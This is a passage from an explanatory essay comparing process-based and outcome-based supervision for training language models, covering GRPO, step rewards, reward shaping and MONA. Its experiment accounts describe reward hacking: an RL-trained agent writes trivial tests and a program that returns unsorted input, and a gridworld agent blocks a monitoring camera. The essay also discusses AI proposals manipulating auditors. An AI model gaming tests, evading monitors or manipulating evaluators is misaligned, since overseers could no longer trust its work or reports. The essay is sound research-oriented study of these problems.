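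This limits what the supervision covers without making it outcome-based. SFT supervises the process of writing the solution, but the student can still produce the text by a different internal process. Training may have some effect on that internal process. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a student trained on its teacher's reasoning shifted its attention towards the sentences the teacher relied on. This shift was a side effect, since the training did not evaluate the student's attention.

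The other doubt comes from Ought's remark that neural networks are always partly outcome-based. Ought's first example of supervising outcomes is adjusting a network's weights to reduce its training loss, which is what SFT does. Yet the same essay classes imitation of human demonstrations as process-based. The two statements are about different parts of the system. The demonstration provides each line of working for the model to imitate, but the weights inside the network are adjusted only to reduce the overall loss, and no one specifies what each weight should do.

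The amount of computation between one supervised token and the next still matters. Ought thinks developers are better placed to know what each part of a system is doing when they limit opaque computation and uninterpretable intermediate states. A worked solution gives the network a target for every token of the reasoning, whereas answer-only training requires it to solve the whole problem before the first token of the answer. Ought's concern therefore applies most strongly to answer-only imitation, which was already outcome-based.

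### What to ask about a demonstration dataset

The training code won't answer most of these questions, so a dataset's documentation has to.

- Who wrote the text: a person, the model itself or another model? If it was another model, what was it trained on, and did its rewards depend on outcomes?
- What did the writer know? Someone who had seen the answer, or how a decision turned out, may have written a justification in hindsight.
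- Is the reasoning original, or is it a summary or a reconstruction?
- What did the developers throw out, and by what test? Removing solutions with bad steps supervises the process. Keeping only the trades that made money supervises the outcome, even if people made every trade.
- How many examples did they keep for each problem, and what happened to problems with no successful attempt?
- Which tokens count towards the loss: the reasoning, the answer or both?

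## Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against test cases, and the result becomes the reward. RLVR usually learns from incorrect solutions as well as correct ones, unlike fine-tuning on solutions filtered for correctness.

### From a checked answer to an update

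*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. When a program evaluates the responses, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem. The main training run in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 per question.
2. The program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
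3. The software converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the solution did better or worse than its group.
4. Training makes every token of an above-average solution more likely and every token of a below-average one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The advantage of solution i in a group of G is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.

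Correct solution: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Wrong solution: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If seven of the eight solutions had been correct, each correct solution would have an advantage of +0.38, and the incorrect one would have −2.65.

If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. This happens in about 10% of groups of eight when the model solves a problem 25% of the time, and in about 66% when it solves the problem 5% of the time. *VeriGate* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward at all on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training.

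All the tokens in a solution share one advantage, so a wrong step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the rest. Suppose one of the two correct solutions is the face-mask solution from Uesato and colleagues' study. Its nonsensical line, "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the sound lines around it.

Comparing several solutions corrects some of this. If three of the eight solutions begin with the same line and one of those three is correct, the average push on that line is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3, or about +0.19. GRPO would have given the line the same push if its reward had been 1/3, the fraction of the three solutions that were correct. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with answer-only rewards is equivalent to a method that scores every shared opening by its average result, provided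 that training makes one update per batch and weights all tokens equally.

The title is fair if "process" means only that separate steps get separate scores. But each score is an average of final-answer checks, so the proof doesn't make GRPO process-based in the sense of judging steps on their merits. A nonsensical line that never prevents a correct answer doesn't lower the score. Once a solution diverges from all the others in its group, its remaining tokens all get the same advantage.

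### One response or many turns

RLVR is outcome-based if methods are classified by the unit that gets a score. The program checks only the final answer and gives the whole response one score, and training passes the credit back through the response to the first token.

The test of consequences is less decisive for a mathematics problem that the model answers in one turn. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such a problem with a conversation, in which the user's next message is unpredictable. In a mathematics problem, each new piece of text is added to the text before it, and nothing outside the model responds. The whole solution, including the answer, is then one step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. The program therefore checks what the model wrote rather than a consequence of it.

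The same is true of a person who reads a single response and approves it, so the consequence test cannot separate RLVR on such a problem from that kind of approval. They differ in how much the evaluator looks at, since the program ignores the working and a person may read it. This is reasoning from the definitions, not an experimental result. It also fits programming problems less well, because the grader has to run the code, and what code does when it runs is arguably a consequence of writing it.

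Training an agent that works over many turns is outcome-based by both tests, the unit of the score and its dependence on consequences. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trains a model that writes search queries, reads the passages that come back and eventually answers. The reward is a single number computed from the answer, and no query gets its own score. Each set of passages ends a step, so the credit for an early query depends on what the search returned and what the agent did next. The same is true of an agent that edits code, runs it and edits it again.

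Giving a model a tool can therefore change where training on a mathematics problem falls between process-based and outcome-based supervision. *AgentMath* (2025) applies the GRPO formula to the whole trajectories of a mathematics model that uses tools. The answer key is the same as for a model working alone, but the tool's output now comes from outside the model, between the early steps and the reward.

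### Rewards for format and length

Developers often add smaller rewards to the answer check. A format reward, for example, might require the model to put its reasoning between two markers or its final answer in a box. An evaluator can check the format from the text alone, without knowing whether the answer is right, so the reward meets the definition of process-based supervision. But it covers only the form of the response, so a model can earn the full reward even if the text between the markers is nonsense.

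Even so, small details of the format check can change what a model learns. Singh and colleagues' usual checker accepted the last number in a response if no answer was boxed, and some models stopped boxing their answers during training. A stricter checker prevented this without lowering accuracy.

A program can also measure the length of a model's reasoning without checking the answer. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) added a length penalty after RL had made its model's reasoning much longer. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy on the paper's benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, perhaps because some of the tasks need many steps.

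*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes the opposite problem. After about 70 rounds of GRPO training, the model's responses suddenly became much shorter as it began guessing. The researchers first tried rewarding length by itself, then decided that the problem was rewarding it separately from accuracy. Their final version gives the length bonus only when the answer is correct. This makes the bonus outcome-based, because a long, careful solution with a wrong answer no longer receives it.

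### Scores for individual steps

Human labels are the most direct way to supervise steps. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on labels for each step of a solution and another on final results, then had each pick the best of many solutions to MATH problems. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the model trained on step labels picked solutions with correct answers more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. This comparison tested how well the reward models chose between finished solutions, which is easier than staying reliable while RL trains another model to maximize their scores.

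Labels of this kind are process-based, but the training algorithm can still combine the labels for different steps. *DeepSeekMath* includes a second version of GRPO that normalizes step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. Good later steps can therefore cancel the penalty for a bad one, as with the travel assistant's choice of reseller.

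*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) loses detail about individual steps in another way. A program compares each step with the calculations in a reference solution, and the reward is the proportion of steps that match, with a penalty for very long solutions. GRPO then applies this one number to the whole response, so training can still reinforce a wrong line in a mostly correct solution. A model with half a billion parameters trained this way scored 63.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.8% when only the answer counted. However, in a closer look at 45 problems, 22% of its solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers. The paper's table of results doesn't support the abstract's claim that the step-trained model produced more valid steps.

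Human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, which *G3PO* (2026) credits with automating step labels, replaces them with the success rates of sampled continuations. Singh and colleagues use a version that cuts each solution at five places and samples four continuations from each cut. They credit each segment with the change in success rate from its start to its end.

The table compares three kinds of feedback on the face-mask solution. The last row is based on hypothetical success rates of 25% from the start of the problem, 75% after the first line, 75% after the nonsensical line and 100% once the model has written the answer.

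| Feedback | Works out six masks a day | "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" | Multiplies by two, answers 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check with GRPO, two of eight correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Human step labels | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Change in success rate | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 |

The final line is marked as a failure under the human labelling because it comes after the first major mistake. The success rates do not penalise the nonsensical line because it did not make a correct answer less likely. Like the travel assistant's continuation shares, the success rates are outcome-based, but they assign credit more finely than a single answer check does.

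They also take a lot of computation. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the continuations took up 91% of the tokens generated. After the same number of updates, the model trained with step scores was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and the model with step scores finished 14.3 points behind. With the same training time, it was 7.8 points behind. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four narrowed the equal-token gap to 6.8 points. The researchers got more from choosing problems that the model was likely to solve about half the time, which gained 0.8 points on this model and 1.7 on a smaller one. All of their main experiments used small models and mathematics, so the results could differ for larger models or other subjects.

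*VeriGate* uses step scores more sparingly. It runs ordinary GRPO when a group contains both correct and wrong solutions, and uses a learned step-scoring model only when every solution fails. The method is therefore outcome-based in the first case, while in the second its classification depends on how the step-scoring model was trained. One of the two step-scoring models used was Math-Shepherd, whose labels come from continuations, so even the fallback can be outcome-based.

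### When step rewards leave the goal unchanged

Developers who add step rewards usually want the model to learn faster without changing what it is trying to achieve. Potential-based shaping, a technique from 1999, guarantees this by adding a difference between two scores to each step's reward:

r′_t = r_t + β·Φ_(t+1) − Φ_t

Here r_t is the original reward, Φ_t is the score of the situation just before step t, and β is the discount applied to later rewards. The score after the last step must be zero.

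The success rates in the table can serve as Φ. With no discounting, the first line of the face-mask solution gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, the second gets 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, and the third gets 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25. The intermediate scores always cancel when the rewards are added, so every solution's total is its final reward minus the starting score of 0.25. That total is 0.75 for this solution and would be −0.25 for one with a wrong answer, so the best solutions are still those with correct answers.

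The cancellation works whatever Φ measures. For example, a supervisor could set Φ by rating how promising each draft looks before anyone has seen the answer. Each rating would be a foresight judgement, but the training would still aim only at the final answer. This requires crediting each step with all later rewards as well as its own. If each step is credited only with its own reward, nothing cancels, and the model learns to raise the supervisor's next rating.

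Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a general condition for when step rewards preserve outcome-optimal behaviour. Take any history h, meaning everything that has happened so far. Let P(h) be the set of next actions that allow the highest total of remaining step rewards, and O(h) the set that allow the best expected final outcome. Every behaviour that is optimal for the step rewards is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

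P(h) ⊆ O(h) at every history h.

In words, any action with the highest total step reward must also have the best expected outcome. This nearly restates the question, but it shows that the totals matter rather than the individual scores. A step reward can undervalue a good action as long as later rewards make up the difference. A tie can break the condition, because the model may choose the worse of two actions with equal totals. The proof also shows that if every inferior action lowers the expected outcome by at least 0.2, the condition holds whenever the step-reward totals differ from the expected outcomes by less than 0.1.

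Wu and colleagues tested the condition on agents that had to guess a hidden target and could first call tools that returned uncertain evidence. Each step was rewarded for immediate progress, minus a penalty for using the tool. When each call got credit only for its own progress, the agents behaved like a planner that looks one step ahead. As the researchers raised the discount factor, which gave more credit for later progress, the agents behaved more like the best long-range planner. The shift happened between discount factors of 0.5 and 0.7, and the last violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The tasks were small and artificial, with hand-written rewards, though a pretrained language model showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards.

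Meeting the condition is a drawback for someone who wants process-based supervision for safety. If a hack earns the most outcome reward, step rewards that meet the condition leave the hack optimal. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming task, shaping would have preserved the incentive to write trivially easy tests. MONA removes that incentive, so it gives up the guarantee that shaping provides.

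### DeepSeek-R1 and later recipes

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the written reasoning that were in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward is process-based because it scores the reasoning regardless of the answer, but it does not measure whether the reasoning is sound. A later stage also used learned reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety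 model scored the reasoning as well. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used no learned reward models at all. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for rejecting those that score steps:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
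- A learned model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

Only the first two objections are specific to judging steps. The third applies to any learned evaluator, and it is also why DeepSeek avoided using learned models to score final results. DeepSeek did find step-scoring models useful for ranking finished solutions, which is how OpenAI had tested them, and it cautioned that its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

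Some researchers still base the reward only on the answer check. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else, with no learned reward model. Others combine the check with further judgements. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, citing reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi, that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or length. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's model that had to follow instructions a program could check. The developers penalised responses that passed the check but were of poor quality. They judged quality by comparing a response's score from a reward model with the average score of eight responses from a much larger model.

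Developers have also extended RL to open-ended tasks by using rubrics, which list explicit criteria for a good response. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and software combines the results into one reward. A rubric with a dozen criteria may still score only the response as a whole. It supervises the reasoning only if at least one criterion refers to the reasoning and the judge can read it.

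For agents, some researchers are returning to rewards at several levels. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) combines rewards for the final outcome, for stages of the work and for individual tool calls, all written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A reward's level doesn't determine whether it is process-based or outcome-based. Checking that a tool call is well formed before it runs is process-based, while checking what the call achieved is outcome-based, however small the step. *Lean4AgenticRL* describes reliably assigning step rewards over long agent tasks as still "an open problem".

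## Training on an evaluator's approval of each action

An evaluator can score each of an agent's actions by how good it seems, before anyone knows how it will turn out. Training on this approval needs no answer key. If each score affects only the action being scored, the agent also has nothing to gain from tampering with later results. However, training can reinforce only actions whose value the evaluator recognizes in advance.

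### From approval-directed agents to a training method

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In his example, an AI named Arthur works for a person named Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

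Arthur therefore acts well only when both he and Hugh can tell which action is good. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly rather than become determined to oppose him.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a slow but safe detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

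Christiano's proposal is a rule for choosing actions. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a similar approach to training. Karnofsky imagines an AI company that asks some of its systems for a plan that looks good to people, and rewards them for the plan rather than for how well it works. A system trained on results could gain from manipulating anything in the world that affects those results, whereas the only process a system trained on plans could gain from manipulating is the much simpler one in which a person reads and approves the plan.

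*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* restates Karnofsky's version as a repeating cycle in which the AI thinks in isolation and proposes a step, which a simple program then carries out. The email an AI proposed after five hours of brainstorming was one such step. In a small fraction of cases, developers pause the cycle so an auditor can judge the proposal before the program carries it out. The training update then applies only to what the AI did since its previous step.

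Because most steps go ahead without an audit, the AI can do real work alone for long stretches. Training still never reinforces an action for its effects on the world, but it does reinforce whatever persuades the auditor. Byrnes expects the AI's explanations to become gradually more elaborate and turn into manipulation, or even disinformation, wherever the auditor cannot check them. He considers this much less dangerous than training an AI to manipulate people into helping it escape.

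### MONA's objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In a reply to Byrnes, a MONA co-author confirmed that it is the same idea and traced it back to Christiano. "Myopic" here means that training optimizes only one step ahead, so any longer view has to come from the evaluator.

Three objectives show how the method works. In each, the agent is in situation s, and training favours the action a that makes the expression largest.

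Ordinary RL: r(s, a) + V(s′)

One-step RL: r(s, a)

MONA: r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and V(s′) is the expected sum of all later rewards, with any discount applied. One-step RL drops that sum, which has the same effect as setting the discount factor γ to zero. An agent trained this way favors the action with the highest immediate reward, so it may never learn a task whose early steps give no reward. MONA replaces the sum with r_A, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The other term, r_I, is the immediate reward, if the task provides one.

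V and r_A both reward an action for its expected future benefits, but the information about those benefits comes from different sources. V depends on the rewards the agent goes on to collect, so it rises with any trick that increases them, even one nobody understands. The approval score r_A rises only if the evaluator expects the action to help. Farquhar and colleagues call the first source "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward".

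Developers can use an existing training algorithm. In most of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent finish the task, split the trajectory into one-step episodes, added the approval to each step's reward unless the reward already included it, and ran an ordinary update.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient alone. For example, a model might write trivially easy tests and then a program that passes only those tests.

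### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from an action to the things it affects, some of which are utilities, the quantities that training maximizes. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more utility by setting that thing directly. It has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a utility.

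Let a_i be the agent's action at step i, s_i the situation it affects directly, and r_i the reward for that step. In ordinary RL, every reward from r_i to the last one, r_T, is a utility. One path is

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_T → r_T

and there are similar paths to all the rewards in between. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later situation and every later reward.

Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for step i are utilities for action a_i. The paths are

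a_i → s_i → r_I

a_i → s_i → r_A

The action a_i still affects s_(i+1) and everything after it. But none of these later effects influences the utility for a_i, so the agent has no incentive to control any later situation or reward. Even if it knows exactly how to set up a hack that increases the reward at step i + 3, it gains nothing from doing so.

Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, which it could do by making a human rater think an action will turn out well when it won't. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers might succeed in giving a model a character of its own, and that such a model could pursue a hack its training never rewarded.

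### The test-writing experiment

In the test-writing experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. A second copy of the model, with fixed weights, scored the ten tests the agent wrote for each problem. The program's score was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The score for the tests had a weight of only 0.1. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

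A simplified example shows why the two methods diverge. Suppose the evaluator ignores how well tests cover the problem, so it gives full marks to both thorough and trivial ones. The agent's program passes 70% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. The table omits the length penalty.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
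| Score for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit to the test-writing step under ordinary RL | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Credit to the test-writing step under MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

MONA doesn't favour the thorough tests in this example. It only lacks a reason to favour the trivial ones.

The real agents began to differ after 300 to 400 training steps. When asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of each word in a string, the agent trained with ordinary RL tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Both agents got some of the expected answers wrong. By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was openly reward hacking. When asked to sort a list, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted it, but the ordinary RL agent wrote one that returned its input unchanged. It then repeated the same test ten times, checking that the already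 sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back unchanged. Its program was also eight characters shorter than the correct one, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later in training, this agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

The MONA agent did better than the ordinary RL agent on the held-out tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

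Gemini had already trained so heavily on similar problems that it had little left to learn, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" so that RL could recover some of the lost ability. They suspect that this instruction subtly affected what the agent tried. Without it, ordinary RL still learned to hack, while the agent trained with MONA neither hacked nor learned anything new. The difference in hacking therefore doesn't depend on the instruction, but the gain in skill under MONA does, which limits what that gain can show.

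Farquhar and colleagues argue that if training passes step scores back in the usual way, it rewards a process that looks good and also achieves a high final reward. An agent can meet both conditions with a hack that the evaluator doesn't notice.

### The gridworld and the optimization horizon

The programming task has only two steps, so the researchers used a toy world to study longer plans. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. It gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. The hack is to block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

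To generate approval scores, the researchers worked out the best policy for the intended goal, which gives 1 point for the first box and takes away 1 for each further box. They scored each action by how well that policy would do afterwards. These scores imitate an evaluator who already knows the right way to do the task, so in other runs the researchers added random noise to imitate a worse evaluator.

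They then varied the optimization horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50 steps, which is ordinary RL. With perfect approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon between the extremes gave good performance without hacking.

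Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task. But it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. A poor evaluator can therefore be worse for safety than none, at least in this small world.

To test whether MONA does more than make an agent less likely to discover the hack, the researchers used it to train a neural network that started from a policy that always hacked. The network switched from the hack to the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn that behaviour from scratch.

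Looking further ahead doesn't always bring an agent more reward. In a small example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along one path and −1, 10 and −100 along the other would produce these totals. The first path looks better one step ahead (1 against −1) but worse two steps ahead (−9 against 9), so the two-step agent chooses the path with the lower total. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent can start on a long hack by accident if the first steps score well. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee against multi-step hacks, though they think accidental ones are much less dangerous than those that training actively searches for.

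A short horizon also fails to stop reward hacking if the approval comes from outcomes. In another experiment, the researchers had a model with fixed weights finish the task after an early action, then used the final reward as the approval for that action. Each action was still trained only on its own approval, but reward hacking returned because the agent learned early actions that steered that model into the hack. Ordinary RL had already produced hacking in the test-writing task despite foresight judgements of the tests, so protecting against multi-step hacking requires both foresight judgements and a short horizon.

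### Heath's reproduction

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens in the same gridworld when a learned model supplies the approval. The study is only partly an independent replication. Heath reran the version that calculates the best action for each situation exactly, but the main figures, which concern neural networks, come from data that the MONA researchers had released.

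| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row comes from new training. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it rarely did the task.

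The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might have produced an agent that was competent at the task or at hacking.

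The classifiers also make the method harder to classify, because they learn from sampled trajectories what kind of behaviour an action leads to. On a strict reading of the consequence test, their scores come from outcomes, even though the agent gets each score before the consequences of its own action occur.

### Where approval training falls

The four questions give different answers for Karnofsky's version, for MONA and for ordinary RL on the same scores.

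| | Karnofsky's version | MONA, test-writing task | Ordinary RL, same task and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a score? | Each proposed step | The tests, then the program | The tests, then the program |
| Does the score depend on what happened afterwards? | No | Not for the tests, but software has to run the program | Not for the tests, but software has to run the program |
| How far back does credit go? | To the end of the previous step | To the start of the same step | From the program back to the tests |
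| What did the evaluator see? | The proposal | The tests, and how the program ran | The tests, and how the program ran |
| Place | Process-based | Process-based, with an outcome check in the last step | Mixed, and aimed at the final result |

For the series of proposals, Karnofsky's version is process-based by both the consequences and horizon tests. As Byrnes objected, this doesn't extend to the thinking behind each proposal.

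MONA is a little less purely process-based, because its immediate reward r_I can measure an outcome. In the gridworld, the agent gets a point when the box drops into the hole. In the programming task, the reward depends on software running the code. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward, so these outcomes count as part of the step that produced them.

That is reasonable when steps are small, but it would let a developer call almost anything MONA. Suppose a company defines a whole year of trading as one step and uses the year's profit as the immediate reward. This fits MONA's formula, but it is ordinary outcome-based RL. Anyone who claims that a system uses MONA should therefore state the step size and the source of the immediate reward. Ratings of single chatbot responses, as in RLHF, raise the same question about what counts as a step.

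### How much the evaluator may know

Researchers who accept the consequence test still disagree about how much the evaluator may find out before judging an action.

Farquhar and colleagues allow prediction markets as a source of approval, but they warn that traders might notice that an agent has set up a hack and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it would be undeserved. The evaluator would then approve the hack without understanding it. In a post about three months later, the MONA researchers were stricter. They wrote that an evaluator must not use a highly accurate simulator to foresee an action's result and then rate that result, and they gave a prediction market as an example of such a simulator.

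The travel assistant shows why the stricter line makes sense. Its choice of the unknown reseller scored 0.7 in the simulator, and an accurate prediction market would also put the chance of success at about 0.7. Training on either number will reinforce the same behaviour, even though one comes from observing simulated outcomes and the other from a forecast. A forecast made in advance passes a literal reading of the consequence test, but it doesn't keep the agent to strategies that people understand unless the forecasters explain their reasons and the evaluator uses them.

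A smaller exception in the other direction concerns agents that use a computer. One MONA author recommended letting the evaluator see the screen that appears immediately after an action. This would help catch simple errors, such as a click on the wrong link, and the author considered it safe. Strictly, though, it makes the score a hindsight judgement, because the new screen is a consequence of the action. The exception seems harmless for a click on a menu, but it would matter much more if the action were sending an email and the next screen showed the reply.

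People also disagree about whether an evaluator's discussion of a proposal counts as a consequence of it. In an online exchange, Christiano defined process-based RL by the consequence test, but would let the evaluator read a justification, hear a debate or talk to AI assistants before deciding. Another participant replied that if an evaluator discusses a proposal with a large group of people and AI assistants, the AI has already acted, because the proposal has affected everyone in the conversation. By that standard, the score depends on a consequence even if nobody carries out the proposal.

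The reply is partly right, since a proposal can influence its readers, and Byrnes expects training to make proposals better at influencing them. But taken to its limit, the reply would rule out any evaluator who reads the proposal. A more useful distinction is how far the influence can spread before the proposal is scored. A manipulative proposal can do little harm if its only reader is an auditor with no other duties, but it can do much more if people across a company spend a week discussing it in meetings. The participant who raised the point thought that limiting an AI's concern to such conversations would be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe, but was unsure how short-sighted the AI would have to be.

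### The cost in capability

Byrnes's strongest complaint about Karnofsky's version is that an AI trained this way may be unable to do anything important. The AI aims only to make its next proposal look good in an audit. It has no interest in whether its project succeeds, and lacks even an ordinary employee's interest in next week's meeting with the boss. The auditor therefore has to supply all the judgement about what would advance the project.

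Judging a proposed action is hard if the auditor hasn't been doing the work. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor would need detailed knowledge of the design so far to recognize that. The auditor has to pick the question out from perhaps a million similar-looking proposals that would achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is sensible. Byrnes thinks auditors could do this only by repeating much of the project themselves.

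An auditor also has trouble judging an AI's requests for information. For example, an AI working on a laser sensor might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can check whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training therefore favours requests that seem likely to resolve the AI's doubts over those that actually would.

Finally, the method rules out good actions that nobody can explain in advance. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. An auditor would have rejected the move, because experts at first thought it was a blunder and people understood that it was brilliant only after the game.

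Byrnes suggests that the cost could be "potentially infinite", assuming that future AI will learn much as a human brain does during its lifetime. He says this estimate may not apply to systems built on language models. In 2023, he thought that the cost for existing AI might be zero or even negative, and he worried that he had missed good counter-arguments.

Farquhar and colleagues concede the point about move 37 and agree that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary RL, since it doesn't try to maximize the total. They think this loss is worth accepting when developers can't trust the reward. Go has a perfect measure of success, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the measure is flawed, a baffling action that scores well could be brilliant or a hack, and the evaluator can't tell which. The test-writing agent earned less reward under MONA but wrote better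 programs.

They also argue that MONA can exceed its evaluator, because recognizing a good action is often easier than thinking of one. One of their theorems proves a limited version of this claim, for the case where the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over immediately afterwards. MONA then always picks the action that gives the expert the highest expected reward. That action is at least as good as the expert's own choice, so the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert, whereas perfect imitation could only match the expert. The proof assumes exact approval scores and perfect optimization, so it doesn't show that a human auditor could guide an aeroplane design.

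A reader of the blog post asked whether the evaluator might as well choose the actions itself. One of the authors replied that their agents had improved even though the evaluator was built on the same model. The author admitted that the comparison was imperfect in the programming task, where only the agent had instructions to perform badly. Still, the author expected the same result from a capable model that had not already specialized in code.

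The same author expected the agent to recover from mistakes on everyday tasks. If the evaluator wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, it can approve going back at the next step, because it sees the agent's past actions. The agent might be slow, but it would still book the table. Seeing the history also partly addresses Byrnes's complaint about context, though an evaluator could read the record of a long project without understanding it. Another participant suggested having two AI systems argue over which next step is better, so that a human judge could follow work too long to read.

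None of this shows how much performance would be lost on long, difficult projects. The author who gave the restaurant example declined to predict how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they thought monitoring was enough, and recommended studying it for much more capable ones. A reader asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to hack, and one of the authors agreed that such tests were needed. The researchers had tried more realistic settings at the start but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL working on language models, and most of the core team had since moved on to other work.

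## Why RLHF is called both outcome-based and process-based

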